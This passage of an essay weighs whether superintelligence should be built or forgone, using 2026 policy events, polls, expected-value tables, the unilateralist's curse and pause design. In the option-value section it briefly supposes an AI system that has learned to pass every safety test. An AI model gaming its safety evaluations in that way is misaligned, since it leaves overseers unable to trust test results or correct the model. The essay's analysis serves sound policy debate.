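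By November the companies were discussing limits. In the second part of his essay, Amodei asked for laws that would let the US government block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which, if sincere, means that OpenAI's leaders accept forgoing the technology in principle.

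To slow down together, AI companies would first have to agree on how to measure a model's capabilities. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that companies could easily game it. Competition law is another obstacle. Within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow down, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). If companies can't lawfully agree to slow down, governments would have to require it.

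### What governments and voters want

The US government has already shown that it can force a company to withdraw an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

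Donald Trump has been less consistent about whether he wants to use this power. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he set up a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as America stayed close to China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). That position falls well short of support for a treaty that would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

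China's government talks more readily about international rules. It proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it has also told Chinese industry to adopt AI as widely as possible. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither China nor the United States was worried enough to agree to a halt, and neither has publicly offered one since. Even though the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, both governments stayed out when six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

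American voters are more cautious than their president. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These answers suggest that a slowdown would be popular. They are weaker evidence of support for forgoing superintelligence, because neither question mentioned the cures or money that people might have to give up.

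Opinion also varies between countries. Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. A worldwide ban would need support in both groups.

A disaster could change this quickly, though not necessarily in a sensible direction. AI Impacts notes that the 1986 Chernobyl accident was a good argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to have no reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, while France kept building reactors.

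## What to choose under each answer

Anyone deciding what to do about superintelligence needs an answer to both questions, whether it would be good and whether people could avoid it. The answers combine in four ways:

| | People could avoid it | Someone will build it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Good on balance** | Choose the timing | Shape it |
| **Bad on balance** | Forgo it, if enforcement costs less than the harm | Delay it and limit the damage |

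If superintelligence would be good and is avoidable, people should build it, though not necessarily now. "Good" here means only better than never building it, and launching it in ten years might be better still. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) distinguish two aims, that humanity eventually reaches its potential and that it does so soon enough for people alive today to benefit. They add that someone who cares little about the distant years of their own life might want to delay superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival could be briefly very dangerous.

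If advanced AI would be good and someone will build it anyway, there is little point in campaigning for it. People can still influence how careful the builders are and who shares the gains, and they can write rules before competition makes rules harder to adopt. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worry, for instance, that countries competing for business might drop laws against mistreating digital workers. If full automation is inevitable, effort spent on shaping it would do more good than effort spent on hastening it. The founders of Mechanize, who think it is inevitable, conclude instead that people should hasten it.

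If superintelligence would be bad and people could avoid it, they should forgo it unless enforcing that choice would do more harm than superintelligence would. In that case, they should settle for a weaker limit. Somebody has to enforce the choice, and an authority with the power to inspect every large data centre could abuse that power.

If advanced AI would be bad and someone will build it anyway, people should still try to delay the harm and make it less severe. A delay gives people more years of ordinary life and gives researchers and governments time to prepare. It is worth much less if nobody uses the time to prepare, or if a careless developer uses it to catch up with a careful one.

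Hardly anyone can be sure which of the four cases is true, and "avoidable" is a matter of degree, so people have to work with probabilities.

### What difference can one actor make?

A single government, company or researcher can affect whether anyone builds superintelligence, how safe it is, and when it arrives. Suppose that forgoing it is worth 0, success is worth +1 and a catastrophe is worth −4. If the risk of catastrophe is *p* and the chance that anyone builds it is *b*, the expected value is:

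*b* × [(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4] = *b* × (1 − 5*p*)

The break-even risk is 20 per cent. Now suppose that the risk is 25 per cent, so that building superintelligence would be a mistake, and that there is a 90 per cent chance of somebody building it. An actor who can't control the others might make a difference in these ways:

| What the actor does | Chance that anyone builds it | Risk if they do | Expected value |
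|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 25% | −0.225 |
| Joins in and makes the field more careful | 95% | 22% | −0.095 |
| Joins in and intensifies the race | 95% | 27% | −0.33 |
| Campaigns against building it | 70% | 25% | −0.175 |

The careful entrant does the most good, even though it makes it more likely that someone will attempt a bad outcome. It could sincerely wish that nobody were building superintelligence and still be right to join in. The entrant who intensifies the race does the most harm, yet the two differ by only five percentage points of risk. A company would need to know which kind of entrant it would be before joining in.

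The ranking also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If it were worth −99 instead of −4, the careful entrant would give about −20 and the campaign about −17, so the campaign would be better. The two are equal when a catastrophe is worth about −6.4, which corresponds to a break-even risk of about 14 per cent. People who would accept a higher risk should prefer the careful entrant, and people who would accept only a lower risk should prefer the campaign. This helps explain why people who agree about the danger can disagree bitterly about whether to work at an AI company. Someone who counts future generations will usually value a catastrophe far below −6.4.

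The table leaves out timing. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and that the careful entrant, by adding money and talent, brings superintelligence forward by one year. The risk would then be about 27.8 per cent without its precautions, and 24.8 per cent if they still removed three percentage points. The expected value would be −0.227, almost exactly what it was without the entrant, so the acceleration would cancel almost all the benefit of its precautions.

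### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who work on dangerous technology often say that someone else would do it if they didn't. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that another applicant would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer could give the same excuse.

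Glover separates this excuse from a weaker one, that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that share alone.

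If 1,000 AI researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year, each brings it forward by about nine hours. That small contribution still accounts for a thousandth of whatever good or harm comes from the earlier arrival.

Replacement is a harder problem, because a researcher whose job would otherwise go to someone equally good may not make superintelligence arrive any sooner. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes this difficulty for consequentialists. Because they judge acts by their results, they seem unable to condemn acts that are disastrous together but make no difference individually.

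Glover answers by looking at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal can encourage others, which Glover calls a spiral, although nobody can predict when one will start.

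Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it badly, working just hard enough to keep it. This scientist would have to lie every day for years, and Glover doubts that anyone could keep the lying from spreading to the rest of their life. This is a good warning to anyone who plans to join an AI company to slow it down from inside.

Side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, who might do more good by accepting the job. Some people would still refuse, on what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may enter the world, but not through me. Glover admires people who live like this, but he thinks they can care too much about not doing wrong themselves when others suffer as a result. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives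 but offer to free 19 if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses in order to keep his integrity, 19 people die who could have been saved.

"Someone else will" is sometimes a good reason, but the person who gives it has to show that the replacement would be about as capable, careful and quick. This may well be true for a typical engineer at a large company, but it is much less likely for a company's founder or one of the few researchers who can find a new method.

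### When the most optimistic person decides

Even well-meaning developers face the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of them decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

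In their model, *N* agents each estimate the value of a project, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. Suppose that the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the project is good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

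1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

This comes to about 50 per cent for four agents and 58 per cent for five, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased. AI companies have a financial reason to be optimistic, which makes the problem worse. But they read the same research, so their errors are less independent than the model assumes.

An agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by supposing that it is the only one in favour. If nobody else is willing to go ahead, the others probably have evidence against the project. For projects that are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Agents who can communicate could pool their evidence or take a majority vote, which in the model does almost as well as knowing the true value.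 Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but nobody would accept that rule.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. This is a serious objection to letting the leading AI companies settle the matter among themselves, because many of the people most worried about superintelligence decided not to start an AI company and would have no vote.

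The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four think would help. A worldwide ban on superintelligence that could be lifted only by unanimous agreement might therefore last too long. If lifting the ban would be good, but each of five members independently had a 16 per cent chance of thinking otherwise, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one blocked it.

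One objection is that people who acted alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. The objection is strongest when mistakes are small or reversible, because a society can then recover from many bad experiments and keep the benefits of a few good ones, but it couldn't recover from a launch that kills everybody.

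### Speeding up protection

People who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to make sure that protection against it arrives first. This strategy is called differential technological development, but the idea is much older than the name. In ancient China, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that they hoped to make aggression pointless.

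Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing, as alignment research tries to do with AI. Defensive technologies reduce the damage it does without changing it, as better cybersecurity would if AI systems attacked computers. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as supporters of narrow AI tools hope those tools will.

The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented terrible epidemics in the Americas. Bostrom made a similar point about AI in a 2002 passage quoted on the forum page *Differential technological development*. He thought superintelligence could reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence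 safer. This was a reason to want superintelligence before nanotechnology, but not before the means to control it.

Faster safety research can achieve as much as a delay. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, leaving a 25 per cent risk at launch. If better funding raised the rate to 15 per cent a year, the risk at launch would be about 19 per cent, just below the break-even point in the worked example. At the old rate, researchers would need another 2.7 years to reach that level.

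Protective work also benefits from the unilateralist's curse. If ten foundations consider a useful safety project and nine wrongly reject it, the tenth can still pay for it. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good disagree less about how to make it safer, and that scientists welcome new funding much more than new restrictions.

The strategy requires people to know in advance which technologies are protective, and they have often been wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects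 and sometimes change its timing.

AI safety is a difficult case because the same work can protect people and bring the danger sooner. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell. Some protections also can't be developed before the systems they are meant for, because researchers learn a lot about controlling a system only by studying one like it. A funder should therefore prefer safety work that would help even if competitors copied it, such as ways to detect deception, over work that mainly makes a product better.

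### The value of being able to wait

Someone who doesn't know how dangerous superintelligence is can gain a lot by finding out before deciding. Suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 40 per cent, which averages 25. With the values from the worked example, launching now is worth −0.25 and never launching is worth 0. But if researchers could discover the true risk first, and launched only if it was 10 per cent, the expected value would be:

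0.5 × (1 − 5 × 0.1) + 0.5 × 0 = +0.25

The ability to wait is worth more than either choice people usually argue about. Economists call the value of being able to wait "option value". It is greatest when one choice is irreversible and the other isn't, and a launch is almost completely irreversible.

This calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test were right only 80 per cent of the time, the option would be worth 0.10. The option would be worth nothing if the test were wrong a third of the time, or if the system had learned to pass every safety test. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has promised investors a launch date may not be willing or able to do so.

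Waiting also involves some irreversible loss, because people die in the meantime. About 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so the loss from a delay of two or three years would be much less than 0.25 on this scale, but the loss from a delay of forty years might be more than that.

People can also lose the option to pause before they need it. A government that doesn't know where the large data centres are can't pause them at short notice, and two countries that have never inspected each other's centres will find it hard to start during a crisis. Preparing to pause is therefore a separate decision from pausing, and it requires giving up much less. The philosopher William MacAskill, who disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on many points, wrote in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would be "extremely valuable to have the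 option to slow down".

### How a pause can go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and nothing happens, people may ignore the next warning. The campaign could also turn violent, or provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers.

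A pause could also shift the danger elsewhere. Research might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. A pause that exempted national security would push research towards the military, which is less open and more interested in weapons. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI might advance more suddenly and dangerously after the pause than it would have without one. During the pause, people would still face the risks of existing AI and other threats, without the help that better AI might give.

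Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful system of control, which could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

These dangers depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom compares three cases:

| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | It needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | It may last only a few months |
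| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer and bind every company in the country | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | It leaves the fewest places for the work to continue | It becomes permanent, or needs oppressive enforcement |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive. He also suggests a limited version of the third, in which America and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

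The list is useful to anyone designing a pause, but it is weaker as an argument against having one. It gives no probabilities, and no single pause could fail in all these ways, because a pause that drives research underground doesn't also end it forever. Some of the dangers exist even without a pause. Armies already want AI, and a race between countries could concentrate power as surely as a ban could. A fair comparison would count only the extra danger that the pause adds.

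If safety work during a three-year pause cut the risk from 25 per cent to about 18, the expected value in the worked example would rise from −0.225 to about +0.08. If the pause backfired and the risk rose to 30 per cent, the expected value would fall to −0.45. A pause with an even chance of either outcome would average about −0.19, which is slightly better than not pausing, even after allowing for the roughly 2 per cent of people who would die in those three years. Opponents of a pause therefore need to show that it would probably backfire, or that a failure would be much worse than assumed here.

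They have a stronger case against a permanent ban. If a ban cut the chance of superintelligence from 90 per cent to 10, it would improve the expected value by 0.2. But if enforcing it added a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world tyranny, and that was as bad as the catastrophe, this would cancel the gain. If both disasters were valued at −99, the gain from the ban would be almost four times the expected loss from the added risk of tyranny. So people who think extinction incomparably bad can reasonably accept the danger of enforcing a ban, provided they don't think tyranny would be even worse.

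### What a government should do

A government can change all three things that matter, because it can forbid a project, set safety standards and slow the work down. This is what the four answers imply for a government, a company and a researcher:

| | Government | Company | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good, avoidable** | Set the level of safety a launch must reach | Show outsiders the evidence of safety before launching | Work on whatever is holding up a safe launch |
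| **Good, inevitable** | Share the gains and protect those who lose | Compete on safety as well as ability | Work on safety, or on who benefits |
| **Bad, avoidable** | Negotiate a ban and ways to check it | Stop, and support a rule that binds rivals | Refuse to help, and work on verification |
| **Bad, inevitable** | Buy time and build defences | Stay out unless it would clearly reduce the harm | Work on safety and defence |

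A government that is unsure which row is right can still find out where the advanced chips are, agree on inspection methods with its rivals, and pay for safety research. These measures would be useful whichever row is right, and they cost little compared with either a ban or a catastrophe. The government should also decide whether it wants AI to develop faster or slower before it makes other policies that affect the speed. Bostrom's examples are chip export controls, taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

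*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life in human rights law and the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under that principle, a state shouldn't put off preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish how much governments must do, and either strict safety standards or a ban might satisfy it.

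Citizens also disagree about whose interests count. On LessWrong, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where each moral view has some seats and none gets everything it wants. Members who speak for future people would vote against an immediate launch, and members who speak for the sick would vote against a permanent ban, so the parliament would probably reject both. A delay with a condition for ending it would be an obvious compromise.

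### What a company should do

A company thinking of joining the race should ask how its entry would change the field. In the worked example, joining helps if it makes everyone more careful and does harm if it makes them hurry. If the company thinks these are the only two possibilities, it needs to be at least 45 per cent sure that it would make everyone more careful for joining to be better than doing nothing, and about 66 per cent sure for joining to be better than campaigning.

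Founders are poor judges of this, since almost all of them believe they are the careful kind. Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei's main motive for pressing ahead is glory and ambition rather than money, and warns that intelligence doesn't protect against motivated reasoning. He wrote this before Amodei called for a slower pace, and nobody can judge another person's motives with much confidence. But the warning applies to any executive who would become rich and famous by concluding that the world needed their company. A company could reduce the problem by letting outsiders judge its effect on the race and stating in advance what evidence would make it stop.

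A company already in the lead faces a different choice, because leaving wouldn't undo what it has built. If it stopped alone, the next company would take its place, perhaps with fewer precautions. It can instead use its lead to work on safety, publish methods that make models safer, and keep private those that only make them more powerful. If it thinks superintelligence would be bad and avoidable, it should also ask for a law that would bind both it and its rivals. A company that says it continues only because of competition has no good reason to lobby against such a law.

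### What a researcher should do

A researcher has little influence on whether anyone builds superintelligence but may have some on how safe it is. In the worked example, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 18 times as much as lowering the chance of building it by one point. The ratio is high because the risk is close to the break-even level, so a small reduction removes much of the expected harm. If a catastrophe is valued at −99, the ratio falls to just under four. Safety research is therefore a good choice on either valuation, unless the researcher would be several times better at changing policy than at reducing risk.

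Choosing an employer is harder. A safety researcher at a leading company can work on the strongest models, but may also help the company attract talent and reassure regulators. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be bad, and whose main effect would be to speed the company up, should work elsewhere. Even if the company could replace them within a month, they could be doing something more useful. But someone who would persuade the company to delay a dangerous launch has a good reason to stay for as long as the company listens to them.

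A researcher who justifies working on advanced AI by saying that someone else will build it anyway should keep checking whether that is true. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project, but left after coming to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.
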